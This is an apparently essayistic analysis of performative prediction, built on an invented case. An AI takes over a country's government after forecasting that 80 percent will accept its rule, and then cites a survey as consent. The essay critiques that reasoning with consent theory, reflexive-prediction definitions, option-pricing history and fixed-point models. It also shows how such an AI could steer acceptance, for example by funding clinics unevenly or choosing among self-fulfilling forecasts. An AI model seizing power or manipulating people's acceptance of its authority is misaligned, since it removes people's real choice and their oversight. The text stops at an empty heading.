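# Performative Prediction and a Ruling AI's Forecast of Consent to Its Own Authority

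## A ruling AI that predicts people will accept it

Performative prediction is prediction that changes what it predicts. When an app forecasts a clear road, for example, drivers take that road and it fills up. The term comes from machine learning, but social scientists had already spent decades studying the same effect as self-fulfilling and self-defeating prophecy. Performative prediction becomes a political problem when the forecaster governs, or is about to, and forecasts that people will accept its rule. If they do, they may have accepted it anyway, or the forecast may have caused them to, and the difference may matter to whether the forecaster has any right to rule.

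In an invented case, a country of ten million adults already lets an AI system run its tax office, hospitals and power grid. Parliament is deadlocked, and the AI has the means to take over the rest of the government. It forecasts that 80 percent of adults will accept its rule, meaning that a year from now they will be complying with it and will consider it at least tolerable. It publishes the forecast and takes office on that basis. A year later, an honest survey finds that 80 percent do accept its rule, and the AI cites the survey as confirmation. There was no vote, and nobody knows what the figure would have been without a forecast (the baseline).

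The AI's argument for its own authority runs like this:

1. The AI forecast that most people would accept its rule.
2. Most people then accepted it.
3. A forecast that comes true has found a fact about the people it describes.
4. So the people consented to the AI's rule.
5. So the AI may rule.

Lines 1 and 2 are true by stipulation, but everything after them is open to dispute. Line 3 assumes that people were already willing to accept the AI's rule and that the forecast only detected this. Line 4 uses the word "consent", although the evidence was only about acceptance. Line 5 needs a theory of what gives anyone a right to rule, and it must also account for the two million adults who did not accept.

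The idea that an AI might act on people's predicted approval is more than twenty years old. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. The AI in this case relies instead on the approval of people as they are. But Yudkowsky's plan also lets predicted reactions change what the AI does now: "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". He noticed that this creates a loop, because the AI's output would be one of the main forces shaping the future it was using to decide what to do, and he was still looking for a way to keep the calculation from looping forever. He would probably have disliked the AI in this case. He thought an advantage of his plan was that humanity never hands its destiny to "an external god", and he saw no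 reason to believe a politician who claims to follow a man's will while the man protests.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) asks whether a superintelligent system could legitimately hold even a limited office within a constitution. Rost draws on the philosopher David Estlund's point that knowing better does not by itself give anyone authority over others, and illustrates it with *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a risk-scoring program inform a criminal sentence but not determine it. Rost also warns that a system that models people far better than they can model it could anticipate and shape the measures they use to judge its record. A survey of whether people accept the system's rule is one of those measures.

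### Acceptance, acquiescence and consent

In *Of the Original Contract*, the Scottish philosopher Hume describes a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning. The man stays and obeys the captain, but Hume thought it absurd to say that he freely consents to the captain's command. He acquiesces, which means he goes along without resisting, whatever he thinks of the arrangement. If after a week he decides that the captain is doing a tolerable job, he now accepts the captain's command, since acceptance is acquiescence plus that attitude. Consent, by contrast, is a person's own agreement, given in a way that can confer a right. A passenger who buys a ticket knowing that the captain gives the orders at sea has consented.

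Hume also had a real case in mind, the English Revolution of 1688, in which a majority of some seven hundred men changed the succession to the throne for nearly ten million people. He did not doubt that most of the ten million "acquiesced willingly", which in the terms above is acceptance. But they had no choice in the matter, and the new regime punished anyone who refused to submit. Hume concluded that going along with a government can count as consent only if a person believes that the matter depends on his choice. Someone who finds the AI already in office, with a published forecast that nearly everyone will put up with it, has little reason to believe that his choice matters.

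Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, makes things harder still for line 4. For him consent is an act, and a deliberate one. Approval is only an attitude, and it has no bearing on what a person owes a government or what the government may demand. Silence can be an act of consent, in the right setting. His example is a Chairman Jones, who tells his board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, so everyone has consented. Simmons sets five conditions for reading silence in this way:

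- It is clear that the situation calls for consent, and the person knows it.
- There is a reasonable period for objecting, and the person knows how to object.
- It is clear when that period ends.
- Objecting is reasonably easy.
- Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences for the objector.

If Jones asks objectors to signal by cutting off an arm at the elbow, silence around the table means nothing.

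The AI's year in office falls well short of these conditions. It never told people that their silence would count as consent, and it set no deadline for refusing. It is harder to judge whether people could refuse safely, but they might well hesitate to defy the body that runs the hospitals. The survey doesn't solve these problems, because it recorded what people thought of the AI, while Simmons's conditions concern what they did.

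The AI could instead make the weaker claim that people would have agreed if asked. A good forecast might show that. Simmons allows that a person's behaviour can "imply consent" in this sense, but denies that this is the same as giving consent. He quotes Jeremy Bentham's joke about a sultan of Morocco who congratulates his people on being bound only by laws that have their "virtual consent", because their virtual representative, the sultan himself, makes all of them.

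A fair reply is that hardly any government would pass the same test. Simmons himself concludes that in most modern states consent binds only a tiny minority of citizens. Hume called consent the best foundation a government could have, but thought it so rare that governments must have some other foundation too. The AI could then say that it is no worse placed than existing governments, and rest its claim to authority on good administration instead. The philosopher Joseph Raz, for example, holds that an authority is justified if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. That may be a better argument than the one in the case, but it is a different one, because it doesn't depend on a forecast of acceptance.

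### Two senses of legitimacy

Line 5 relies on the ambiguity of the word "legitimate". In the descriptive sense, a government is legitimate when the people under it believe that it has the right to rule. Social science got this sense from the sociologist Max Weber. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Weber thought the belief could rest on long tradition, faith in a leader or trust in legality, and he cared about it because it keeps a social order stable more reliably than self-interest or habit does. In the normative sense, a government is legitimate when it has the right to rule, whatever people believe. In *Critical Responsiveness*, Rossi (2024) turns the two senses into two questions: why people put up with others' power over them, and whether they should.

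The AI's survey results don't satisfy even the first sense. The 80 percent of adults who find an AI government tolerable may not believe it has any right to govern, just as a person can tolerate a neighbour's piano playing at midnight without believing he has a right to do it. The AI clearly does have what philosophers call de facto authority, which means that it claims the right to rule and enough people go along to make the claim effective.

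Suppose the survey had asked the stronger question, and 80 percent had said that the AI does have the right to rule. Most philosophers would still say that this belief doesn't by itself give the AI that right. On John Locke's view, nobody may be subjected to another's political power "without his own consent", so the other two million would remain free whatever the majority believed. Rossi discusses Amanda Greene's argument that Weber's kind of legitimacy is a sound moral standard for judging regimes. On a view like that, the AI could skip line 4 and infer its right to rule directly from people's belief in it. Rossi would first exclude beliefs that support a power structure but are products of it, because relying on them would make the powerful judges in their own affairs. Bernard Williams had a similar worry about acceptance that power itself has produced. If Rossi is right, we can't tell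 how far the 80 percent supports the AI's right to rule without knowing how people came to believe in it.

### What a correct forecast establishes

A probabilistic forecast gives the probability of an event, such as a 30 percent chance of rain tomorrow. Checking such a forecaster requires a long record, because one day's weather cannot show whether 30 percent was right. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, the statistician Dawid describes the usual check, which is to collect all the days on which the forecaster said 30 percent and count how often it rained. If it rained on about 60 of 200 such days, the forecaster is calibrated at that value. A forecaster whose forecasts match the frequencies at every value is well calibrated.

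As Dawid points out, a forecaster who gives the long-run average chance of rain every day will be calibrated, but the forecasts won't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. The AI could be more informative by giving different groups different probabilities. Suppose it gave half of the ten million adults a 90 percent chance of accepting its rule and the other half a 70 percent chance. It would be calibrated if about 4.5 million of the first group and about 3.5 million of the second accepted, which makes 8 million in all, the 80 percent in its forecast.

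But calibration compares forecasts with outcomes, regardless of what caused the outcomes. A weather forecaster with cloud-seeding planes could send one up whenever it had rained on too few of the days he gave a 30 percent chance of rain. His record would be as good as an honest forecaster's, but it wouldn't be evidence that he understands the weather. The AI has a similar power to influence whether people accept its rule, so a good record isn't enough to support line 3.

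### Announcing a forecast and acting on it

The best-known account of how a forecast can make itself true is the parable of a bank in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948). The Last National Bank is sound one morning in 1932, when a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors who believe the rumour queue up for their money, the queues alarm other depositors, and the bank fails within days. The people who predicted the collapse helped to cause it, whereas astronomers who predict the return of Halley's comet don't affect its orbit. Merton added that the prophet will cite events as "proof that he was right from the very beginning", and the AI uses its survey in the same way.

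The AI's case differs from Merton's parable in a major way, because nobody knows how many people would have accepted the AI without the forecast and the takeover. Merton wrote the parable, so he could say that the bank was solvent, and by his definition a self-fulfilling prophecy has to start out false. (Later writers often use the term for any forecast that makes its own event more likely.) The survey of the AI's acceptance would give the same result if 80 percent of people would have accepted it anyway, or if only 35 percent would have and the forecast and the takeover raised the number.

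The rumour ruined the bank because people heard it. Pollsters affect events mainly in the same way, by publishing numbers from which readers learn something about one another. This can help a ruler. Hume thought that many usurpers are safe only because their own followers, who may all want them gone, don't know what the others think. A doubter who reads a published forecast of 80 percent acceptance will not expect much help.

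A forecaster with power can also make a forecast come true by acting on it, even if nobody else hears it. Merton's main examples are of this kind. White trade unionists in the United States believed that black workers were natural strikebreakers, so they kept them out of the unions. After the First World War, thousands of black workers who were unemployed and shut out of the unions took work from employers facing strikes, and the unionists took this as confirmation. Merton reports that the strikebreaking all but disappeared where unions later admitted black workers, so it had come from the exclusion and not from anything in the workers.

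The AI both announced its forecast and acted on it. By taking office, it changed people's choice from whether to have an AI government to whether to resist one that was already running the hospitals. It could also act on forecasts for each district, for example by giving clinics more money where it expects only 40 percent of people to accept its rule. A pollster can't do these things, although a political party that reads the poll may be able to do some of them. Keeping the forecast secret would prevent the effects of announcing it but not the effects of acting on it.

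Merton's test cannot be used here because there is no second country where the same AI made the same forecast but did not take power. Also, only forecasts that lead the AI to take power can be checked. If it had forecast 30 percent, it would presumably not have taken power, and nobody would have learned whether the forecast was right.

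## What makes a forecast self-fulfilling or self-defeating

Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy covers only beliefs that start out false, so we can't tell whether it covers the AI's forecast without knowing whether people would have consented anyway. Philosophers of science have revised the definition several times since 1948. They still disagree on two questions that matter when the forecaster governs, which are whether anyone has to believe a forecast for it to count as self-fulfilling and how much difference the forecast has to make.

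### From false beliefs to changed probabilities

The philosopher Roger Buck, writing in 1963, used a forecast about wheat. An agricultural economist foresees a glut and a sharp fall in the price. Farmers believe him and plant other crops, so the glut never arrives and the price may even rise a little. Buck called a forecast like this reflexive. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, quotes the four conditions he set, which come to this:

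- The forecast would have had a different truth value if it had been private instead of public, or public instead of private.
- Its being public or private led the people involved to hold the beliefs they acted on.
- They believed the forecast and acted on it, or would have done so if they had heard it.
- Something about its publication, or about the consequences, was abnormal or at least unexpected.

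Merton asked whether the belief was false at the outset, while Buck's first condition concerns what would have happened otherwise. His last condition fits a ruler's forecasts poorly. If governments routinely announced forecasts of their own acceptance, and everyone expected acceptance to rise as a result, the forecasts would no longer count as reflexive even though they still raised acceptance.

Merton had also claimed that such forecasts are "not found among predictions about the world of nature". In 1956, the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum offered a counterexample in which a computer predicts that a missile will miss its target and sends it new instructions, so the missile changes course and hits. Buck replied that the missile follows instructions, whereas the farmers act on beliefs. In *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"* (1963), Grünbaum called Buck's account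 of the social cases "perceptive and sound", but he had directed the missile example at Merton's claim. Buck concluded that he and Grünbaum were engaged in "a polite exercise of talking past each other".

Harel thinks the answer follows from the definition. If reacting means acting on a belief, only agents can react, but they can react to a forecast about anything. Many scientists once expected the snow leopard to die out soon. Governments and conservation groups acted on that expectation, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature stopped classifying it as endangered, though nobody can say how many leopards there would have been without those efforts. The missile is still a useful comparison for a ruling AI, because the missile's computer makes the forecast and acts on it without any audience. An AI does something similar when it reads its own unpublished forecast for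 a district and sends more money to the clinics there.

In 1973 George Romanos dropped the reference to beliefs from the definition. For him a forecast is reflexive if the way someone words it and passes it on helps cause it to turn out true or false. In *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, Kopec (2011) requires only that passing the forecast on have this effect, whatever its wording. He treats a forecast as a claim that something will happen, and says people can express a claim by building an institution around it. By putting a new pupil in the group for poor readers, a school tells anyone who knows what the group is for that she will read badly. On this view, taking office could itself spread the AI's forecast.

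Kopec also found a mistake in Romanos's account of causation. Romanos called a forecast self-fulfilling if spreading it was enough, in the circumstances, to bring about the event, but the event might have happened anyway. Kopec therefore called a prediction strongly reflexive if spreading it is enough to change whether it comes true, and weakly reflexive if spreading it changes the probability of the event. A weakly reflexive prediction is weakly self-fulfilling if it raises that probability and weakly self-frustrating if it lowers it.

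He uses an election between Smith and Jones to show why the weak version is needed. Smith leads by nine among voters who have made up their minds. Ten others will each toss a coin, heads for Smith and tails for Jones. An analyst concludes from her data that Jones will win. If she keeps quiet, Jones wins only if all ten coins land tails, so her forecast has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right. If she announces it on television, 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for the predicted winner. Jones then leads by nine and loses only if all ten coins land heads, so the forecast has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being right.

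The broadcast reverses the result for every sequence of tosses except two. Jones would have won anyway with ten tails, and Smith wins despite the broadcast with ten heads. Because of these two exceptions, the forecast is not strongly reflexive, which would require a guaranteed reversal. Kopec doubts that any forecast in the social sciences meets that requirement, since chance nearly always plays a part. Weak reflexivity allows for chance and comes in degrees.

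Harel rejects these definitions, from Romanos's to Kopec's, as too broad. Suppose a scholar predicts how many articles a group of journals will publish next year, and his figure would be one too high, but he publishes the prediction in one of those journals and his own article makes up the difference. By Romanos's and Kopec's definitions the prediction is self-fulfilling, although nobody reacted to it or needed to read it. Harel's own definition requires people to react to what a forecast claims. He calls a theory self-defeating if its forecasts were true in an earlier period and false in a later one, people in the later period believed them, that belief explains what the people did, and what they did was enough to make the forecasts false. He defines a self-fulfilling theory the same way, with true and false swapped.

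Harel compares two periods because nobody can observe what would have happened without a forecast, whereas anyone with the data can check how a theory did before people believed it. This helps an economist who has years of unpublished wheat forecasts. It helps much less with the AI, which announced its forecast and took over the government at the same time, so comparing the years before and after cannot separate the effects of the forecast from those of the takeover. Harel's last condition also requires knowing what would have happened without the forecast, because a record of hits and misses doesn't show that people's reaction caused the difference between the periods.

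### Four forecasts of acceptance

The definitions lead to different conclusions about the AI's forecast. They are easier to apply if we read the forecast as "at least 80 percent will accept", since a forecast that exactly eight million people will accept would almost never come true.

Suppose first that the baseline was 85 percent, so the forecast would have come true anyway. The forecast would not be self-fulfilling in Merton's sense or in Kopec's strong sense. It would be self-fulfilling in Kopec's weak sense if the announcement raised the chance of reaching 80 percent from, say, 95 to 99 percent, even though it would almost certainly have come true without the announcement. So showing that the AI's forecast was weakly self-fulfilling would not be enough to show that it produced the acceptance.

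Suppose the AI keeps its forecast secret but acts on it. Michelson (2023), in *Reflexive Measurement*, would say this is not reflexive, because the people under study have to be aware of what the forecaster is doing. His example is a researcher counting cars at a junction who keeps stepping on the cable that powers the traffic light. She changes the traffic, but the drivers know nothing about her study. For Kopec, the answer depends on whether acting on a secret forecast disseminates it, and his school example suggests that it does so only to people who know what the action means. Harel's definition could cover officials who read the secret forecast, believe it and act on it, because the people who react need not be the people the forecast is about. It could even cover the AI itself, if the AI counts as an agent, which Harel thinks possible in principle but doesn't assert of present systems.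 Michelson's awareness requirement makes sense for an experimenter who worries about what subjects know, but it doesn't suit a ruler, because it would leave out any amount of steering that the public never heard of.

Buck and Harel do not count a forecast as reflexive if the AI announces it but nobody believes it. Harel stresses that a prediction can be public and still discredited. But disbelief can also have effects. Michelson imagines the chairman of the US Federal Reserve presenting the annual economic forecast on television in ancient Sumerian. Nobody would understand it, but investors might well lose faith in the institution. Similarly, if the AI forecasts that 80 percent of people will accept an AI government and they don't believe it, they may decide that the AI is lying, and acceptance may fall. Kopec's weak version covers this case, and the forecast would be self-frustrating.

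A forecast that moves people in opposite directions is the hardest case for all the definitions. Suppose that baseline acceptance is 60 percent in both the cities and the countryside, with five million adults in each. After the announcement, acceptance rises to 80 percent in the cities and falls to 40 percent in the countryside, so the national figure is still 60 percent. If the announcement also left the chance of 80 percent acceptance nationally unchanged, the national forecast was not even weakly reflexive, although at least two million people changed their minds. A forecast of 80 percent for the cities would have been self-fulfilling, and the same forecast for the countryside would have been self-defeating. Harel is right that calling a forecast reflexive makes no sense without saying whose reaction is in question.

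Kopec's weak definition is therefore the most useful one for judging a ruler, once it is widened to include acting on a forecast as well as announcing it. Judging a ruler still also requires knowing how many people changed position, and which ones.

### Models that change what they describe

Sociologists came to the same subject from economics, under the name "performativity". They took the word from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who used "performative" for utterances that do something instead of describing something, such as "I do" at a wedding. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie drew the distinctions that most later writers use, in a 2006 book on financial models. Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, quotes them in order to criticise them:

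| MacKenzie's term | What happens |
|---|---|
| Generic performativity | People in the economy use a theory or model |
| Effective performativity | Their use of it has an effect on the economy |
| Barnesian performativity | Their use of it makes the economy more like the model |
| Counterperformativity | Their use of it makes the economy less like the model |

The term "Barnesian" refers to the sociologist Barry Barnes. MacKenzie's main example is the pricing of options. A call option is the right to buy shares at a set price up to a set date, and for a long time nobody had a good way to work out what one should cost. The economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a model in 1973, which Robert C. Merton, son of the sociologist Robert K. Merton, refined. MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* reports that when the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened that April, options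 there cost 30 to 40 percent more than the model implied. Mathew Gladstein, one of the first traders to use the model, phoned Scholes and told him, "Your model is a joke." Scholes persuaded him that the market prices were wrong, and Gladstein asked his firm for more money to sell the overpriced options.

Prices soon fell towards the model's level. The model may have caused this, but the new exchange had also replaced informal deals with standard contracts and professional competition, and MacKenzie and Bamford say that nobody can be certain how much each contributed. Their stronger evidence of the model's influence comes from the prices of different options on the same share. Each option's price implies a figure for the share's volatility, meaning how much the share's price fluctuates, and according to the model all the options should imply the same figure. Black sold traders sheets of model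 prices, with instructions for finding pairs of options that implied different figures. The traders bought the cheaper option and sold the more expensive one, which would have pushed the two figures closer together. The economist Mark Rubinstein tested whether the figures matched and found that they broadly did.

Then the model's use helped to undermine it. In the 1980s investment funds bought "portfolio insurance", which applied the same mathematics to limit their losses and required them to sell more and more as prices fell. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 percent. The futures contracts that the insurers mainly traded fell 29 percent, which had a probability of 10<sup>−160</sup> under the model's assumptions. It is still uncertain how much the insurers' selling deepened the crash, but option prices have never returned to the pattern that Rubinstein found.

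A forecast of acceptance could fail in a similar way. An AI that trusts a forecast of 80 percent acceptance might stop listening to complaints, and acceptance might stay at that level for years before it collapsed.

In MacKenzie's terms, the AI's forecast is at least effective, because the AI took office on the strength of it. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, make the same claim about machine-learning systems in use generally. For example, when a prosecutor's office ranks cases with a predictive score, the score affects which witnesses get interviewed and so how strong the cases become. Whether the AI's forecast is also Barnesian depends on what acceptance would have been without it, which is unknown. It is Barnesian if acceptance would have been 35 percent and the forecast raised it to 80, or if acceptance would have been 90 percent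 and the forecast lowered it to 80. Both cases count because the forecast brought acceptance closer to the predicted level, whether or not the ruler gained by it.

Mäki's criticism shows a further problem with a forecast of consent. In Austin's sense of "performative", saying "I agree" in the right circumstances is itself agreeing, not a cause of agreement. An economic theory changes things only after people learn it, believe it and use it, and Mäki thinks that calling both things performative hides the difference. MacKenzie and Bamford concede that using a model is not like a medieval monarch making a man an outlaw by calling him one. Ortmann (2026), in *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?*, keeps the word but distinguishes "reflexive" performativity, in which a statement affects its own truth through its consequences, from "constitutive" performativity, in which making the statement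 creates the thing it refers to.

The AI's forecast can only be reflexive in Ortmann's sense, which means it can at most cause people to consent. An AI that lawfully held office might appoint a judge by announcing the appointment, but it couldn't make ten million people consent by announcing that they will, because people have to consent through their own words or acts.

### How common self-fulfilment is

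In 1961 the philosopher Ernest Nagel called it "undeniable" that self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions occur often in human affairs. Lowe (2018), in *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science*, is more cautious, and examines the case many social scientists regard as the clearest. In 1981 Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames tested the prediction that people will contribute nothing to a public good if they can leave it to others. Across the experiments, people usually gave between 40 and 60 percent of what they had, but graduate students of economics gave about 20 percent. Fabrizio Ferraro, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Robert Sutton argued in 2005 that economics had made its own prediction come true here, by teaching its students that selfishness is normal and appropriate.

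Other researchers have found the same gap many times, but they disagree about the cause. Some studies suggest that training in economics makes people more selfish, and others suggest that selfish people choose economics. Ferraro and his colleagues cited no test of the mechanism they proposed. Lowe doesn't try to say how common self-fulfilling science is, since that would take evidence from many disciplines.

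Whether a forecast counts as self-fulfilling depends on how its effect is measured. Suppose an experimenter tells half the participants that they are predicted to give nothing, and they then give 20 percent while the others give 50. The prediction is still false, and the chance of its coming exactly true has hardly risen, so by Kopec's measure it had almost no effect. Lowe would measure how much closer the prediction brought behaviour to what it described, and by that standard the effect is large. Similarly, if 35 percent of people would have accepted the AI without a forecast, and 75 percent accepted it after a forecast of 80, the forecast was false, but four million more people accept the AI than would have done so otherwise.

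Santos and Rodrigues (2009), in *Questioning the performativity thesis*, are sceptical even of a favourite example, the US government's auctions of radio frequencies. They conclude that the auctions did not make auction theory true in any meaningful way, and were not a convincing case of the weaker kind of performativity either. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, suspects that the weaker kind is too easy to satisfy. Markets consist of what people do, so a theory that people use in them will nearly always have some effect.

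On this evidence, weak effects are probably common, while strong self-fulfilment is hard to find. In option pricing, perhaps the best-documented case, a new exchange helped produce the effect, which lasted only until 1987. But that isn't very reassuring about a ruling AI, because Scholes and Merton were young economists who couldn't make any trader use their model, whereas the AI can compel people through its control of the tax office.

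The AI's power could also provoke people to defy its forecast. Harel argues that some self-defeating forecasts fail because people set out to make them fail, which he calls vicious reactivity. He imagines wheat growers who think a ministry's economist has set their price too low. They deliberately grow less than he predicted, at some loss to themselves, to discredit him. The forecaster has to announce a prediction first, so opponents who control the outcome can always choose a different one. A forecast that at least 80 percent of ten million adults will accept the AI would fail if just over two million refused to comply. They would have a motive to refuse, because the AI has staked its authority on the figure.

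MacKenzie called it a "crude claim" that any formula for option prices would have made itself true if people with enough authority had proposed it. The claim is crude because a trader who relies on a bad formula can lose money to one who doesn't. But a government has fewer competitors to correct it. If the AI had forecast 60 or 95 percent acceptance, actual acceptance might have moved to that figure instead. If so, the survey's 80 percent reflects the AI's choice of forecast as much as anything about the public.

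## How more than one forecast of acceptance can come true

A forecaster who expects people to react to a forecast can try to adjust it for their reaction before publishing it. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this was hopeless in economics, because once any forecast was widely believed, people's reactions would make it false. Correcting it would only give them a new forecast to react to. He compared the problem to Sherlock Holmes's flight from Professor Moriarty on the Dover train. If Moriarty plans to catch him at Dover, Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work that out too, in which case Holmes should stay on the train, and so on without end.

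The ruling AI could get stuck in the same way. Suppose it will take office whatever it forecasts, and 35 percent of adults would accept its rule if it published no forecast. It publishes a forecast of 35 percent. Some people who were ready to accept the AI change their minds when they learn that nearly two-thirds of adults won't, so acceptance falls to 29.8 percent. The AI corrects its forecast to 29.8 percent, and acceptance falls to 24.4 percent.

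### Why there is usually a correct forecast

Two papers in 1954 answered Morgenstern, one by Herbert Simon and the other by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani. Simon wrote about the effect of polls on elections, and Grunberg and Modigliani mainly about the price of a commodity. They asked whether any forecast would be right once people had reacted to it, instead of correcting a forecast step by step.

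Let *p* be the share of people that the AI forecasts will accept its rule, and let *f(p)* be the share who accept it after hearing that forecast. This rule *f* is the reaction function. A forecast is correct if *f(p) = p*, which makes it a fixed point. Grunberg and Modigliani relied on a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, but for a single percentage the proof is short:

1. If the AI forecasts 0, acceptance cannot be lower than that, so *f(p) − p* is zero or positive.
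2. If the AI forecasts 1, meaning everyone, acceptance cannot be higher than that, so *f(p) − p* is zero or negative.
3. Suppose that *f* is continuous, which means that acceptance never jumps when the forecast changes very slightly. Then *f(p) − p* doesn't jump either as *p* goes from 0 to 1.
4. A quantity that starts at or above zero, ends at or below zero and never jumps must equal zero somewhere. At that point *f(p) = p*.

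On a graph, the reaction curve has to meet the diagonal, where acceptance equals the forecast. Brouwer's theorem extends this result to several forecasts made at once, such as one for each district.

Buck, who had used the wheat farmers to define reflexive forecasts, accepted this result but misread it. He thought a correct public forecast was possible only if repeated corrections settled on some value. Grunberg and Modigliani called this "an admittedly tempting mistake" in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965). A fixed point can exist even if repeated correction never reaches it. Suppose that acceptance always equals the share of people forecast to refuse, so that *f(p) = 1 − p*. A forecast of 50 percent comes true. But if an AI starts with a forecast of 70 percent and uses each result as its next forecast, acceptance will alternate between 30 and 70 percent forever. If the AI knew *f*, it could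 publish 50 percent straight away.

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, gets the same kind of cycle from a model of "hermits", people who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, such as drivers who take whichever of two routes they expect to be less popular. The hermits correct their own expectations after each result. If they replace their old expectations completely with the latest result, they swing back and forth indefinitely, but if they adjust only part of the way, the swings shrink and the system settles.

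Palacio-Vera also points out that the 1954 argument requires the forecaster to know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast. A correct public forecast may exist without the forecaster ever finding it.

### Ten, sixty and ninety percent

The theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, but there can be more. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money, and three different predictions would each be correct. Their formula can also describe acceptance of a ruling AI. It is only an illustration, and doesn't come from data about any real population:

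*f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)*

The part after the first minus sign is zero when *p* is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent all come true. Other forecasts miss:

| The AI forecasts | Share who then accept |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 15.8% |
| 35% | 29.8% |
| 50% | 47.6% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 82.1% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 94.6% |

The baseline forecast of 35 percent is correct only if the AI does not publish it, but three other forecasts would have been correct if published. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, held that when a public forecast defeats itself, there is usually at least one other that would have been correct. With this curve, the AI's original forecast of 80 percent would be true if it meant "at least 80 percent", but 210,000 people too low if it meant exactly 80 percent.

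The three correct forecasts differ in whether a small mistake shrinks or grows. This depends on the slope of the curve, which is how many points acceptance moves when the forecast moves by one point. Near 10 percent the slope is 0.4, so a forecast one point away from 10 produces acceptance only about 0.4 points away from it. Near 90 percent the slope is 0.64, so mistakes shrink there too. Near 60 percent it is 1.225, so a one-point mistake grows to more than 1.2 points. The fixed points at 10 and 90 percent are therefore stable, and the one at 60 percent is unstable.

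Suppose the AI publishes a new forecast every month, and each forecast after the first repeats the previous month's result. If the first forecast is 55 percent, acceptance falls to 53.8, 52.3 and 50.5 percent in the first three months, then to 22.3 percent after ten months and 10.4 percent after fifteen. If the first forecast is 65 percent, acceptance rises to 66.0, 67.2 and 68.7 percent in the first three months, then to 82.7 percent after ten months and 88.7 percent after fifteen. The same ten million people, with the same reactions, end up with about one million accepting the AI in the first case and about nine million in the second, because the first forecasts differed by ten points.

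Acceptance will drift just as far even if the AI publishes only the first forecast, as long as people then read monthly surveys and react to them in the same way.

More than one forecast can be correct only if people react strongly enough to the forecast. Suppose that changing the forecast always moved acceptance by less than the forecast had moved. If forecasts of 10 and 90 percent were both correct, an 80-point change in the forecast would have moved acceptance by exactly 80 points, which contradicts the assumption. So only one forecast can be correct. If the slope also stays below some limit smaller than one, using each result as the next forecast will always lead to the correct one, and Buck's picture of a forecaster catching up with the public is accurate.

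With the 10/60/90 curve, an AI that published 10 percent and one that published 90 percent would both be exactly right about the same country. This undermines line 3 of the AI's argument, where the AI treats a successful forecast as the discovery of a fact about the people. How each person would react to each possible figure is a fact that doesn't depend on the forecast, but a survey taken after one forecast reveals only one point on the curve. An AI that knew the whole curve could choose which correct forecast to make.

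### Why people might react this way

The curve needs a stretch where a slightly higher forecast wins over a disproportionate number of people. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 threshold model gives a simple reason why it might have one. In the model, everyone has a threshold, the number of others who must join in before he does. In Granovetter's best-known example, a hundred people stand in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The first throws a stone, the second joins him, the third joins those two, and eventually all hundred are rioting. If we replace the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2, only the first person throws a stone. A newspaper might report a radical mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although the crowds are almost identical.

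A person's threshold is the share of adults she must expect to accept the ruling AI's authority before she accepts it herself. A nurse might have a threshold of 55 percent because she thinks resistance is pointless once most people have given in, or because she assumes that so many people must have had good experiences with the AI. If everyone believes the published forecast *p*, then *f(p)* is the share of adults whose threshold is *p* or lower.

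Read this way, the curve describes a country where 8.1 percent of adults would accept the AI whatever they expected of others, and 5.4 percent would refuse even if they expected everyone else to accept. The rest are unevenly spread. Only 5.8 percent of adults have thresholds between 10 and 20 percent, and only 4.6 percent between 90 and 100, but 12.4 percent have thresholds between 50 and 60. Where thresholds are this crowded, raising the forecast by one point raises acceptance by more than one point. (The formula dips by about a hundredth of a percentage point just above zero, which no set of thresholds could produce, but the dip makes no difference here.) The baseline also fits this reading. If people who had heard no forecast all guessed that about 40 percent of others would accept the AI, roughly 35 percent would accept it.

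Palacio-Vera calls people with this kind of threshold "trackers" and gives bank depositors as his example. He finds that if everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one isn't. Nobody can privately predict what trackers will do, because their expectations of one another may shift at any time, but a public forecast settles those expectations. If people only partly believe the forecaster, the public forecast can be false even though the forecaster knows what the result will be. In Palacio-Vera's example, a forecaster publicly predicts seven-eighths but privately, and correctly, predicts half that, seven-sixteenths.

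Thresholds explain compliance better than they explain acceptance, which also requires people to find the AI's rule at least tolerable. If the nurse expects everyone else to give in, she has a good reason not to resist, but a weaker reason to think well of the AI. If forecasts mostly change what people do and not what they think, the curve describes acquiescence, and the results of an honest survey of acceptance would change much less.

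### When no forecast comes true

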